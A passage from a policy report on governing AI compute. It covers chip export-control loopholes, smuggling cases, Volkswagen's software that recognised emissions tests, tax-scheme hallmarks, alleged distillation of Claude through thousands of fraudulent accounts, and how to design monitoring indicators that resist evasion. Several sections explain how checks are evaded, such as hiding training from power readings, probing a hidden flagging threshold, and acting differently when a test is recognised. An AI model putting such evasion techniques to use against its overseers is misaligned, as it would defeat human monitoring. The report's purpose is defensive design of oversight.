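The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States, since chips there have never been exported. A barred company that can no longer rent in Johor could look for capacity in Texas, although other US laws might apply. The new requirement for chips sent to five named countries also gives buyers a reason to use a country that isn't on the list. BIS anticipated this by allowing the Commerce Secretary to add countries, and by threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

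BIS claims that its 2023 control already prohibited rentals in data centres whose exclusive or primary remote user was a barred company, with "primary" meaning more than 50%. According to Katten, BIS encourages companies that may have broken this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable". If a court accepted them, some apparently lawful uses of a gap would have been violations, even where nobody concealed anything.

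### Red flags for smuggled chips

In May 2025, BIS published guidance on preventing diversion, meaning the delivery of goods to someone other than the declared user. Its signs that a buyer may be lying include having bought no advanced chips before October 2022, or having bought far more afterwards. A company founded just after the controls to buy chips that China could no longer import may well be an intermediary. Another red flag is a data centre that cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips, because a buyer who orders 5,000 AI chips for a building that can power 200 cannot be planning to run them all there.

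They also fit many honest companies. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, within weeks of the first controls, and the boom that followed brought in many buyers who had never needed an AI chip before. A red flag based on first purchases after October 2022 therefore had a high false-alarm rate from the start.

The guidance called for particular attention to data centres above 10 megawatts, according to the National Law Review. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a 10-megawatt site can run around 7,000 of them, more than nine times the number at which the November rule applies. Each generation of more efficient chips also lets a site do more computing without exceeding 10 megawatts.

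Restricted chips allegedly reached China through research programme purchases, shell companies and shipments via Southeast Asian countries, according to C4ADS, a nonprofit that studies illicit networks. It examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along these routes, Tom's Hardware reports in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

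C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company. US and Singaporean authorities had been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year over suspected diversion, and it denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang, who was Nvidia's chief executive at the time and has since left the company, called Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed "completely normal" and said that Nvidia had counted every chip. According to Tom's Hardware, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was unclear whether Huang had known about the alleged smuggling, and blamed Nvidia as a whole.

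The two sums are not comparable, because the $13.4 million is the value of chips that C4ADS found on suspicious routes, while the $4.6 billion is the value of purchases, and a purchase is not evidence that anyone diverted the goods. Neither figure measures how much hardware reached China illegally.

In a larger case earlier in 2026, US prosecutors accused people associated with Super Micro, an American server maker, of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through Southeast Asian intermediaries. They alleged that those involved falsified paperwork and used dummy servers, and that the real machines went onward after inspections. If that is true, the scheme apparently defeated in-person inspection, which had seemed a much stronger check than documents. Seeing a server in a rack proves little unless the inspector also confirms that it works and comes back later.

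People convicted of such a scheme face far heavier consequences than a company that redesigns a chip. According to Mondaq, the maximum prison sentence is 20 years, and the maximum civil penalty is about $370,000 per violation or twice the value, whichever is greater.

### Nvidia's conditions for its partners

Reports differ on what Nvidia's limit on its partners' Chinese business measures. The 51% condition mentioned earlier concerns a partner's services, but Outlook India, citing CNBC, reported that Nvidia would not sell to customers who rented more than 50% of their chips to Chinese companies. The difference matters because a data centre could have 90 small European clients and ten Chinese ones that use most of its chips.

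Even if Nvidia counts chips, a percentage measures something different from BIS's limit. These examples assume that a data centre has only H100s and that BIS adds all its Chinese customers together:

| Chips in the data centre | Rented to Chinese companies | Within Nvidia's 50% limit? | Below BIS's 12 million units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 900 | Yes | No |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | Yes | No |

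A percentage limit gets weaker as data centres grow, because an operator can meet it by finding more customers elsewhere without taking any chips away from its Chinese ones. In the first row, BIS's limit is the weaker of the two, although BIS's reading of the 2023 control would still apply if one Chinese company rented all 600 chips. Neither limit works if the operator doesn't know that a customer is Chinese.

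Outlook India reported that after BIS released the November rule, chip sellers warned operators that they could lose access to Nvidia's chips if they rented any capacity to Chinese companies. Banning all such rentals removes the incentive to stay just below 50%, but it gives operators more reason to hide the identity of a profitable Chinese customer. It also cuts off companies whose use BIS would permit.

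Nvidia's other condition concerns the chips' location. Its Fleet Intelligence software, which the operator installs, collects readings from the chips and can estimate their location from how long messages take to travel over the network. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives within 4 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip can be at most about 400 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. An operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows, so a distant chip can't appear to be nearby, provided that the reply really comes from that chip.

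At first Nvidia required its Fleet Intelligence software only of Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted to become official partners. Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user, and had not said whether existing partners would have to join. It later announced that specialised AI cloud companies would have to use the software so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*. Congress may make tracking compulsory. In 2026 a House committee passed the Chip Security Act, which would direct BIS to require location tracking for exported chips, and senators included a version in their annual defence bill.

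Location tracking would help against the kind of scheme that prosecutors in the Super Micro case describe, since a dummy server would not respond and a real one in China would respond too late. A smuggler's simplest way around it is to keep the chip from responding. But honest operators' chips also stop responding when they are switched off for repairs or stored as spares, so Nvidia would need to know how often this normally happens before it could treat a missing response as a warning sign.

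The software does not help against rental, because a chip that a Beijing company rents and uses remotely from its own offices is still at the location listed in its export papers.

### How quickly companies adapted

Companies were much faster than the government, by the dates of the main events:

| Company response | Limit it responded to | Time until the response was public | Time until the government acted on the response |
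|---|---|---|---|
| A800, with slower connections | October 2022 | About one month | About a year after the limit |
| H20, with less arithmetic | October 2023 | About one month | About 18 months after the limit |
| Renting abroad | October 2022 | Not clear | About four years after the limit |

One month is too short to design a chip, even by altering an existing one. But the government had warned Nvidia in August 2022 that the A100 and H100 would need licences for China. Nvidia could also build on existing hardware. The A800 was an A100 with slower connections, and the H20 used silicon that Nvidia was already making. The figures therefore show how quickly a company can adapt when it already has a suitable product and expects a rule.

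The limits almost certainly caused these redesigns. No customer would ask for an A100 with slower connections, and the H20 is unlikely to have fallen just 32 points below a threshold by chance.

The causes of the rental business are harder to separate. Demand for AI computing rose steeply everywhere after 2022, and companies would have built some of the data centres in Southeast Asia without any export controls. US policy also changed direction repeatedly. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and did not replace it until November 2026. During those eighteen months, a company that rented chips abroad may have been following the rules as BIS then applied them. The delay in closing the gap partly reflects disagreement in Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*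 (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed its release. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule at all.

Similarly, a fall in H20 sales would not show that American licensing had worked, because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip in 2025, according to press reports at the time.

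The November rule is a better test because it changed the law for rented chips on a known date. Two unnamed sources told CNBC that sellers soon began looking for other buyers for chips they had meant for data centres with Chinese customers. If the sources are right, this suggests that at least some of the demand depended on the gap.

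## How companies differ from criminal groups

A launderer who deposits $9,500 in cash and a chip maker that designs a processor just below an export limit are both responding to a published number. The launderer commits a crime by splitting his deposits, whereas the chip maker breaks no law. This and other differences affect how quickly an indicator erodes, and they pull in opposite directions:

| | Typical company | Typical criminal group | Does dealing with a company speed or slow erosion? |
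|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Registered, with an address and known owners | Hidden behind false or borrowed names | Slows it, since investigators can connect records from different places |
| Response to the rule | Often lawful avoidance | Usually a crime | Speeds it |
| Skill and money | Can redesign a product or a whole process | Mostly uses cheap methods that anyone can repeat | Speeds it |
| Assets and reputation | Has a lot to lose | Has little that a court can seize | Slows it, if somebody can collect the penalty |
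| Employees | Many, most of whom could work elsewhere | Few, who risk prison or violence if they talk | Slows it, but perhaps not by much |
| Influence over the rule | Comments on drafts and supplies technical facts | None openly | Usually speeds it |
| Hardware under observation | May own it | Usually rents it or steals access | Speeds it |

Companies and criminal groups overlap. A shell company is legally a company, but it may have a false owner and an empty bank account. Hackers who work for a government may have more skill and money than most firms.

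Companies' influence over the rule is the hardest point to judge. Regulators need companies to tell them what is technically possible, and a threshold set without that advice may be useless from the start. But a company that has commented on several drafts knows the final rule's weak points on the day it takes effect, and may have argued for some of them.

Unlike a customer who rents chips, an AI developer with its own data centre controls the readings.

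### Volkswagen and the published test

The German carmaker Volkswagen had a known identity, skilled engineers, large assets and control over the software in the cars that regulators tested. To sell a diesel car in the United States, it had to meet limits on emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which are harmful air pollutants. Regulators checked this mainly in a laboratory, by running the car through a published schedule of speeds on a dynamometer, a kind of treadmill. They used low emissions in this test as a proxy for low emissions on the road, which nobody routinely measured.

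In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began to design an engine for stricter American emissions limits. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised they could not meet the limits with a car that enough people would buy, so they decided to cheat the test with software. The software ran the emission controls in full when the driving matched the published test schedule. Otherwise it cut them back sharply, and the car could emit up to 40 times the permitted NOx. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

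Volkswagen's software was in effect a detector for regulators' tests. Around 2012 parts began to fail in some cars, and engineers suspected that the test mode was straining the exhaust system. In 2014 Volkswagen changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only after recognising a test. It also began using the angle of the steering wheel to recognise tests, since a car on a treadmill drives for miles without anyone steering. Volkswagen told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions.

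Researchers at West Virginia University found the gap by driving the cars on ordinary roads with a portable meter. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, had commissioned them to test three diesel cars in California. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, did not name the models, but Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, later did:

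| Car | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the limit | NOx on the official test cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15–35 | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5–20 | Less than half the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, but about 10 on a hilly rural route | Not tested |

The Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. Cold engines could not explain this, because the road tests began with warm engines, which normally emit less. The researchers had also checked all three cars for fault codes and found none.

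Even so, the result was only a red flag. Thompson and colleagues drew no conclusions beyond the three cars, and the BMW's reading in the hills shows that a car not designed to cheat can exceed the limit on a demanding route. In WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017), Carder said that road emissions three to four times the laboratory level would not have surprised him. The United States had no on-road emissions standard for cars, so a high reading on the road was not in itself a violation.

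Volkswagen used that uncertainty when California's air regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked about the gap. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees supplied test results and presentations that pointed to innocent technical faults, while the regulators asked more specific questions and tested the cars themselves. EPA formally accused the company on 18 September 2015, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

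Disagreement inside Volkswagen did not stop the scheme either. Prosecutors allege that people objected at a meeting about the project, and that the head of engine development approved it anyway. They also allege that in 2012 engineers explained the software to two senior employees, who encouraged them to keep hiding it. Many people at the company could have told a regulator, but the road test exposed the scheme.

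### What the cheating cost

Volkswagen's main American penalties and settlements came to about $20 billion. The company paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, after earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion over the cars and the harm they had done. The total was about $34,000 per car, more than the price of a new Jetta.

Suppose that Volkswagen made a profit of $3,000 on each car, or about $1.8 billion in all. By the earlier calculation of when disguise is profitable, and ignoring the cost of the software, cheating would have lost money on average if regulators had more than about an 8% chance of finding out. The company went ahead, so its managers presumably expected a smaller chance of being caught or a smaller penalty.

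They had some reason to think the chance was small. The road study received about $69,000, just over a third of what the researchers had proposed, and Thiruvengadam says luck played a major role.

The people who made the decision may also have cared less about the penalty than the company's owners did. The head of engine development whom prosecutors accuse of approving the software left that post in March 2011, nearly six years before the guilty plea. A company can have enough money at stake for a penalty to deter it, while the manager making the decision expects to have left before any penalty is imposed.

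### What road testing changed

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers to expect tests beyond the standard cycles, under any conditions a car might reasonably meet in normal use (EPA, 2015). Software that recognises one published test schedule is much less useful when the manufacturer can't predict the test. Volkswagen's settlement also required the company to test its own cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed it.

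American regulators had used a similar remedy before. *Development of a Reference Dataset to Evaluate PEMS Post-Processing Software* (Kappanna, 2015) traces emission standards for vehicles in use to a legal settlement with makers of heavy diesel engines. Regulators had therefore accepted the case for checking trucks in use, but they still relied mainly on treadmill tests for cars.

The European Union made road tests part of the approval of new diesel cars. From January 2016 manufacturers had to run the tests for monitoring, and later the cars' road emissions had to stay within a multiple of the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. Under the plan described by ICCT (2016), that multiple would be 2.1 (168 milligrams) by September 2017 and 1.5 (120 milligrams) by January 2020. The margin allowed for harder conditions on the road, but it also gave manufacturers a new target.

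ICCT did not expect this to be enough. Its *New Real-Driving Emissions regulation* warned that new diesel cars might still emit three or more times the laboratory limit on the road. ICCT estimated that measures such as spot checks on randomly selected cars and a wider range of test conditions could reduce this to 1.2 times the limit by 2022.

The rule seems to have worked better than that warning suggested, though the EU also tightened it in the meantime. Valverde Morales, Clairotte and colleagues (2020) found in *On-Road Emissions of Euro 6d-TEMP Vehicles* that manufacturers had to fit effective exhaust treatment to pass under the wide range of road conditions. TU Dresden (2025) reports measurements from roadside sensors across Europe between 2013 and 2023. Newer diesel cars had long emitted more NOx even as the limits tightened, until the change to road tests brought emissions into line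 with the requirements.

The portable meter used in road testing measured the pollution that the law was meant to limit, so a manufacturer that kept the reading low throughout ordinary driving had achieved the law's purpose. Monitors of AI compute mostly lack such a direct measure, so a customer who keeps a power reading looking normal may still be training a prohibited model.

### Tax schemes and fixed hallmarks

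Volkswagen broke the law, but many companies avoid a rule without breaking it, as Nvidia did with its redesigned chips. Tax authorities have dealt with this for much longer than export officials. Since 2004 Britain has required people who sell tax-avoidance schemes to report certain schemes to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority. Regulations list the features, called hallmarks, that work like red flags and make a scheme reportable. HMRC learns early from the reports how a scheme works and who uses it, but reporting a scheme does not make it unlawful.

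Some hallmarks that make a tax scheme reportable are hard to remove. A scheme is reportable if its promoter could be expected to want it kept secret from HMRC or competitors, or if an experienced client could be expected to pay a premium for it. Charging less doesn't avoid the premium test, which depends on what the client would have paid. The hallmark for schemes sold with standard documents looks easier to avoid, because a promoter can tailor the documents to each client.

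The government has had to keep revising the list. In 2013 it added a hallmark for pay that employers route through third parties. In 2016 it added one for certain financial products and ended an exemption for standardised schemes that were much the same as ones on sale before August 2006. These changes suggest that schemes had moved into the gaps or were already there. They don't show how many moved, and a fall in reports would be as ambiguous as a fall in a compute provider's flags.

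Promoters also gained a stronger reason to avoid the hallmarks in 2014, when HMRC became able to demand disputed tax from users of reported schemes long before a court had ruled. Until then, a report had mainly given HMRC information. Companies will spend more to avoid a flag when its consequences are more serious, even if their conduct is lawful.

The UK Parliament added a general anti-abuse rule in 2013. It covers arrangements that have a tax advantage as a main purpose and that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. The rule doesn't list features, so a promoter can't design a scheme to fall just outside it. A similar rule for chips might have covered Nvidia's A800.

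A general rule also has drawbacks. Companies find it harder to know in advance what is allowed, and the rule doesn't cover schemes that sensible people could disagree about. HMRC must also put a case to an independent panel before using the rule, which takes time, and it still needs the hallmarks to find schemes in the first place. Britain introduced several measures against avoidance in the same few years, so it is difficult to say how much the general rule achieved.

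### Providers that invest in their customers

HMRC does not own shares in the companies it taxes. Most proposals for monitoring AI compute, by contrast, rely on cloud providers, and some of these have invested heavily in their largest customers. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer regulator, examined three such partnerships. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) gives the publicly reported sums:

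| Partnership | Provider's investment | Developer's commitment to spend on the provider's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Cloud providers that invest in AI developers get a large part of the investment back as payment for computing, which the FTC calls circular spending. The providers also hold equity in the developers or rights to a share of their profits or revenue. Much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reportedly took the form of credits for Microsoft's own cloud, which OpenAI spent on training and Microsoft then recorded as revenue (Lee, 2026, *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop*).

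An invented example shows how owning a stake in a customer changes a provider's incentives. Suppose a customer pays $140 million for a training run, of which $14 million is profit for the provider. If the provider reports a suspected violation and loses the business, it loses $14 million. Now suppose the provider also owns 20% of the customer, which is worth $50 billion, and that halting the run would cut that value by 4%. The provider's stake would lose $400 million, so reporting would cost it $414 million. If there is a 50% chance that the regulator would discover the provider's failure to report, the fine needed to make reporting worthwhile rises from $28 million to $828 million.

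A provider with a large stake in its customers may report too few of them, whereas banks that fear fines report too many. This conflict of interest is also concentrated among the few developers that carry out the largest runs, which is where compute thresholds are supposed to work best.

Investing in a developer can also give a provider more information about it. FTC staff found that at least one provider could see its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends, and that partnerships gave providers early knowledge of how much computing the developer would need. At least one partnership allowed employees of one company to work inside the other. A provider with this access could spot a training run that didn't fit the developer's stated plans much more easily than one that sees only billing records, though it might not report the run.

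The conflict of interest can also work against the customer. The FTC notes that each of the three providers also develops its own AI models. A provider might therefore be too quick to report a customer that competes with it and in which it has no stake.

FTC staff studied competition, not the monitoring of misuse, and did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. They relied on companies' submissions up to September 2024 and public information up to January 2025, and the terms may have changed since. The report therefore establishes that providers have a motive to overlook violations, but offers no evidence that any provider has done so. Lee proposes that cloud companies publish the share of their revenue that comes from businesses in which they hold a financial interest. Lee is concerned that such revenue exaggerates the demand for AI, but a regulator could also use the figure to identify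 which providers need an outside check.

### Companies accused of using fraudulent accounts

The comparison of companies and criminals becomes harder when a company is accused of behaving like an account fraudster. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models, and of training their own models on the results. Distillation is a common and lawful technique, but the companies allegedly broke Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives these details:

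| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought | Stated grounds for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading answers | Request metadata traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using tools, computer vision | Metadata matching public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

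These are Anthropic's allegations against its competitors. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips and cites the campaigns as a reason to keep them. Its account describes the kinds of evidence it used but does not include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution from that account alone, and the companies may dispute it. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar allegation to a House committee, that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. This lends Anthropic's account some support, although OpenAI is also a competitor.

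If the figures are right, they show why limits on individual accounts fail. The average account had about 690 exchanges with Claude, which over three months would be fewer than eight a day, well within what an ordinary user might do. Many requests also looked harmless on their own. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

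Anthropic therefore looked for coordination. It says DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and were active at matching times. Trying to avoid notice had created a new sign of misuse, as it does when people structure bank deposits. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise as one operation because it used several types of account and routes of access.

Resellers make this kind of indicator less reliable. Anthropic describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Those customers pay for the service, so their requests can earn the network money while disguising the distillation. Okta cites a report that resellers earn important extra income by selling records of their customers' conversations. An AI company might buy such records without opening any accounts, though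 it would have less control over the questions and might get answers from a cheaper model than the reseller had advertised.

The alleged campaigns combine a criminal's methods with a company's resources. Anthropic says that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A team that can redirect millions of requests in a day could presumably also respond quickly to a new indicator, although in this case it was responding to a new product.

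The companies distilling Claude may also have been easier to identify than money launderers, because their staff post job titles online and they announce products in advance. Anthropic says it matched requests to staff profiles and launch plans. But identifying the companies did not give Anthropic an effective way to penalize them. Its announced responses are better detection, stricter checks on the accounts that fraudsters most often exploit, sharing signs of distillation with other companies and the authorities, and making Claude's answers less useful for training. These may raise the cost of distillation, but the only penalty for a company in China is losing its accounts.

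### Whether companies are easier to deter

One view holds that companies are easier to deter than criminals because they have more to lose. Another is that they are harder to catch, since they can afford better disguises. Both can be true, as the earlier deterrence calculation shows. In these invented cases, a successful violation or redesign is worth $10 million and costs $1 million to carry out:

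| Actor | Chance of detection | Penalty that somebody can collect | Expected result, in millions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company breaking the law at home | 10% | $200 million | 10 − 1 − 21 = −12 | Comply |
| Shell company with no assets | 40% | None | 10 − 1 − 4 = +5 | Violate |
| Foreign company beyond the law's reach | 10% | None | 10 − 1 − 1 = +8 | Violate |
| Company that redesigns its product lawfully | Irrelevant | None | 10 − 1 = +9 | Redesign |

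The large company is four times as hard to catch as the shell company, but only the large company complies. This advantage for enforcement disappears if a penalty can't reach the company or if its response to the indicator is legal. The company's greater skill then makes the indicator erode faster.

Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests, although it should have fit the first row of the table. Companies seem to respond much more strongly to checks they believe will catch them than to penalties they think are unlikely. American banks began filing cash reports in earnest after the Bank of Boston received a small fine, and European carmakers fitted better exhaust treatment once their cars had to pass tests on the road.

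Penalties for individuals could give managers a reason to care about a distant risk, but they can be hard to enforce. When the United States charged six Volkswagen executives and employees in January 2017, it had arrested only one, who was visiting Miami, and believed the other five were in Germany.

The record also includes only companies that somebody caught or accused. Volkswagen's cars passed the official test for years, and exposing the cheating depended on a small study that might not have been funded. Any company that hid its conduct equally well and had better luck is missing from the evidence, so companies probably look easier to catch than they are.

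## Designing indicators that last

Volkswagen's engineers could recognise the official emissions test because it was the same every time. Customers can similarly learn to recognise a compute provider's check if the provider always applies one indicator in the same way. Nobody has found an indicator that a rich and patient customer could never evade, but rule-setters can choose indicators that are harder to evade and set up ways to find out sooner when one stops working.

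### Signs that the activity cannot do without

Indicators are more likely to last if they track something the prohibited activity physically needs, such as thousands of chips for a large training run. Customers can easily avoid signs that the activity doesn't need, such as a login from Beijing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares the resources that AI developers use by how narrowly each one serves large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. Chips do well on both. Power plants are also hard to hide, but everyone uses electricity, and training data and algorithms take up almost no room. The paper therefore bases its proposal on accounting for what chips do.

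Indicators based on what misuse requires also flag lawful customers who need the same things, so these indicators are better for deciding whom to question than for deciding who is guilty. The requirements can also change. A fast network between servers looked indispensable for training large models until developers trained one with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Whoever adopts an indicator should write down why the activity needs what the indicator detects, and check that reason again when methods change.

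Other signs, such as the rhythm of training in a chip's power draw, can be removed, but at a high cost. A provider should compare these signs by the cheapest disguise that defeats each one, since an evader has no reason to buy a more expensive one. Suppose three disguises defeat sign A, at $5 million, $20 million and $40 million, and one defeats sign B, at $12 million. B is the better sign, even though disguises for A cost more on average, because an evader must spend at least $12 million to defeat B and only $5 million to defeat A.

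A government that badly wants a model may pay any of these sums. Lawful customers may also spend more if their most efficient way of working looks suspicious and they slow it down to avoid questions. Providers can reduce that waste by making the questions quick to answer.

### Signs that fail for different reasons

Three signs that each miss 30% of violators will together miss only 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) if they are independent, meaning that a violator who escapes one is no more likely than any other to escape the next. If a single disguise defeats all three, they will together miss the same 30% as one sign alone. The table assumes that each sign also flags 2% of lawful customers, independently of the others:

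| Whom the provider questions | Violators missed | Lawful customers flagged, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who shows one particular sign | 30% | 200 |
| Anyone who shows at least one of three independent signs | 2.7% | 588 |
| Anyone who shows at least two of three independent signs | 21.6% | 12 |
| Anyone who shows at least one of three signs that the same disguise defeats | 30% | 588 |

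In the last row, the provider questions almost three times as many lawful customers as it would with one sign, and catches nobody extra.

Partial dependence also makes combining signs much less effective. Suppose that 10% of violators have a disguise that defeats every sign, and each of the rest has an independent 22% chance of escaping each sign. Each sign still misses 30% of violators overall, but the three together miss 11%, and adding more signs of this kind could not bring that below 10%.

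Indicators based on a chip's power draw, temperature and utilization are likely to fail together, because slowing the job changes all three and the same software reports them. Billed hours, company ownership and employee reports have much less in common. A provider can test whether its indicators fail together by having testers pose as evaders and checking whether those who beat one indicator also tend to beat the others. The violators it has already caught are a poor guide, because a careful evader looks for a single change that defeats every indicator.

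Several good indicators are of little use if they all cover the same route to evasion. Baker and colleagues list four claims that an inspector has to check: that declared jobs took place as described, that those jobs obeyed the rules, that known data centres ran no other large jobs, and that there are no hidden data centres. An evader will choose whichever claim is easiest to fake. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations in known data centres but only 20% of those in hidden ones, an evader who can hide a data centre has only a 20% chance of being caught.

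### Readings from outside the customer's control

Independent indicators should come from sources the customer cannot alter. A cloud company can use its own billing system and electricity meters, but an outside inspector has to bring instruments. Baker and colleagues expect that precise measurement might require one sensor per AI chip, or millions in total. One sensor per server rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

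Secrecy is a harder problem than cost. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used physical signals from running hardware to recover a neural network's design and parameters, and even users' text, so an operator has good reason to refuse when a rival government asks to attach a probe. A probe that samples less often would presumably reveal less, and Gargiulo and Kulp's lost little accuracy at a much lower sampling rate. Inspectors could also analyse the readings on computers that both sides have vetted and that release only a verdict, but somebody would first have to build those computers.

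*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) looks for signals that remain available when inspectors can trust neither the AI chip nor the machine that houses it. Its method estimates whether a chip is busy from timing and memory measurements, without relying on the manufacturer's counters. This does not show what the chip is doing, and the paper presents the method as a complement to other forms of monitoring.

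### Pooled reports

When a customer divides its computing among several providers, someone also has to combine the records. A public office could do this without passing customer lists between competitors. Each provider could report the chip-hours of its largest customers by ultimate owner, and the office would ask for details only if an owner's total across providers passed a limit.

Heim and colleagues point out that the rate of computing matters as well as the total, because it can reveal a customer who trains one model in stages with different providers.

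The result would be a central record of who is doing large-scale AI work, which would be valuable to spies and competitors. Replacing company names with scrambled codes gives little protection, because anyone who knows the method can scramble a public company register in the same way and compare the two. Covering only the largest customers and deleting old records would reduce the risk more.

Some foreign customers might leave. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. They warn that if one country acts alone, customers and the riskiest projects may move to places with less oversight. They suggest an international body like the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to align the rules.

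### What to publish and what to keep private

The law should state what is forbidden, who must report, what records providers keep and what happens after a flag, because customers can't obey rules they don't know about. It does not have to state how a classifier weighs its readings or which servers have a probe. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar division, in which outsiders vet some of the technical details and others stay confidential, so that a violator has to worry about both. The drawback is that outside experts can't find mistakes in the confidential part unless the provider lets a few of them examine it.

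Customers can also work out private settings from how the provider responds to their jobs. If a provider phones a customer as soon as a job scores above a hidden cut-off, the customer can run harmless jobs with different scores and see which ones prompt a call. On a scale from 0 to 100, the customer can find the cut-off in about seven tries by halving the range each time. The provider can disrupt this search by waiting a random number of days before it calls, and by also calling some customers it hasn't flagged.

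Random checks are worth making because a customer can't avoid them by looking normal. But they take up lawful customers' time and may find very little. If there are ten violators among 10,000 customers and the provider checks 100 at random, it has only about a 10% chance of finding any of them. It would do better to draw most of its random checks from the few dozen customers large enough to do serious harm, and only a handful from the rest.

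### A duty that covers evasion, and a date for review

Any published threshold gives some customers a reason to stay just below it. Legislators can forbid anyone to arrange their computing mainly to avoid a report or check, much as they did for bank deposits and tax schemes. A developer who split a training run among ten companies for that reason would then break the law, even if each company stayed below the threshold.

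As with bank deposits, purpose would be hard to prove, and some honest companies would be suspected. The law could protect companies that tell their providers about all their accounts in advance. An evader could claim the same protection, but the provider would then add up the compute used across its accounts.

Thresholds also need a review date. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate cited earlier, a threshold that officials correct every six months would never be more than about 1.7 times too high. If they waited two years, it would be nine times too high by the time they corrected it.

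Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments to be able to halt the largest training runs, and expect any fixed compute threshold to become outdated. They note that the European Commission can update the EU AI Act's threshold without full parliamentary approval. The Act has no formula for doing so, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel meet regularly and adjust the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than before. They also want a substantial safety margin, because performance tests are still imprecise.

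Frequent reviews make it harder for companies to plan and give lobbyists regular chances to weaken the rule. If a threshold expired, a deadlocked government could end up with no rule. It might be safer for the threshold to fall by a set fraction each year unless officials publish a reason to keep it unchanged.

### Measuring erosion

The number of flags can fall because violators have given up or because they have learned to hide, so a provider needs evidence about the customers it did not flag.

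Random audits help a provider estimate how many violators an indicator misses. Suppose the indicator has caught ten violators and 2,000 customers remain unflagged. The provider audits 300 of these at random and finds no violations. By a common statistical rule of thumb, it can be 95% confident that the violation rate among unflagged customers is below 3 in 300, or 1%. That still allows for up to 20 missed violators, so the indicator may be catching anywhere from a third of violators to all of them. The audit also has to check more than the indicator does, for instance by having an independent auditor review the customer's code. Otherwise both may miss the same violators.

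Repeated adversarial testing lets a provider measure an indicator's erosion before real customers learn to evade it. The provider gives an outside team a budget and asks it to run a forbidden kind of job unnoticed. It should record both the share of attempts it catches and the least the team had to sacrifice, such as training speed, to escape detection. If a successful disguise gave up at least half the training speed in spring but only a fifth in autumn, the indicator is eroding, even if it still catches every older disguise.

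The testers should spend most of their effort on new disguises. In Gargiulo and Kulp's hardest case, the detector caught 86–100% of disguised training when only the language model was new to it, but 48–88% when only the disguise was new. A collection of successful disguises would also show evaders how to avoid detection, so the provider should publish the detection rates and keep the disguises private.

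Customers who gather just below a cut-off are another sign of erosion. In an invented example with a cut-off of 750 chips:

| Chips rented | Customers before the rule | Customers after the rule |
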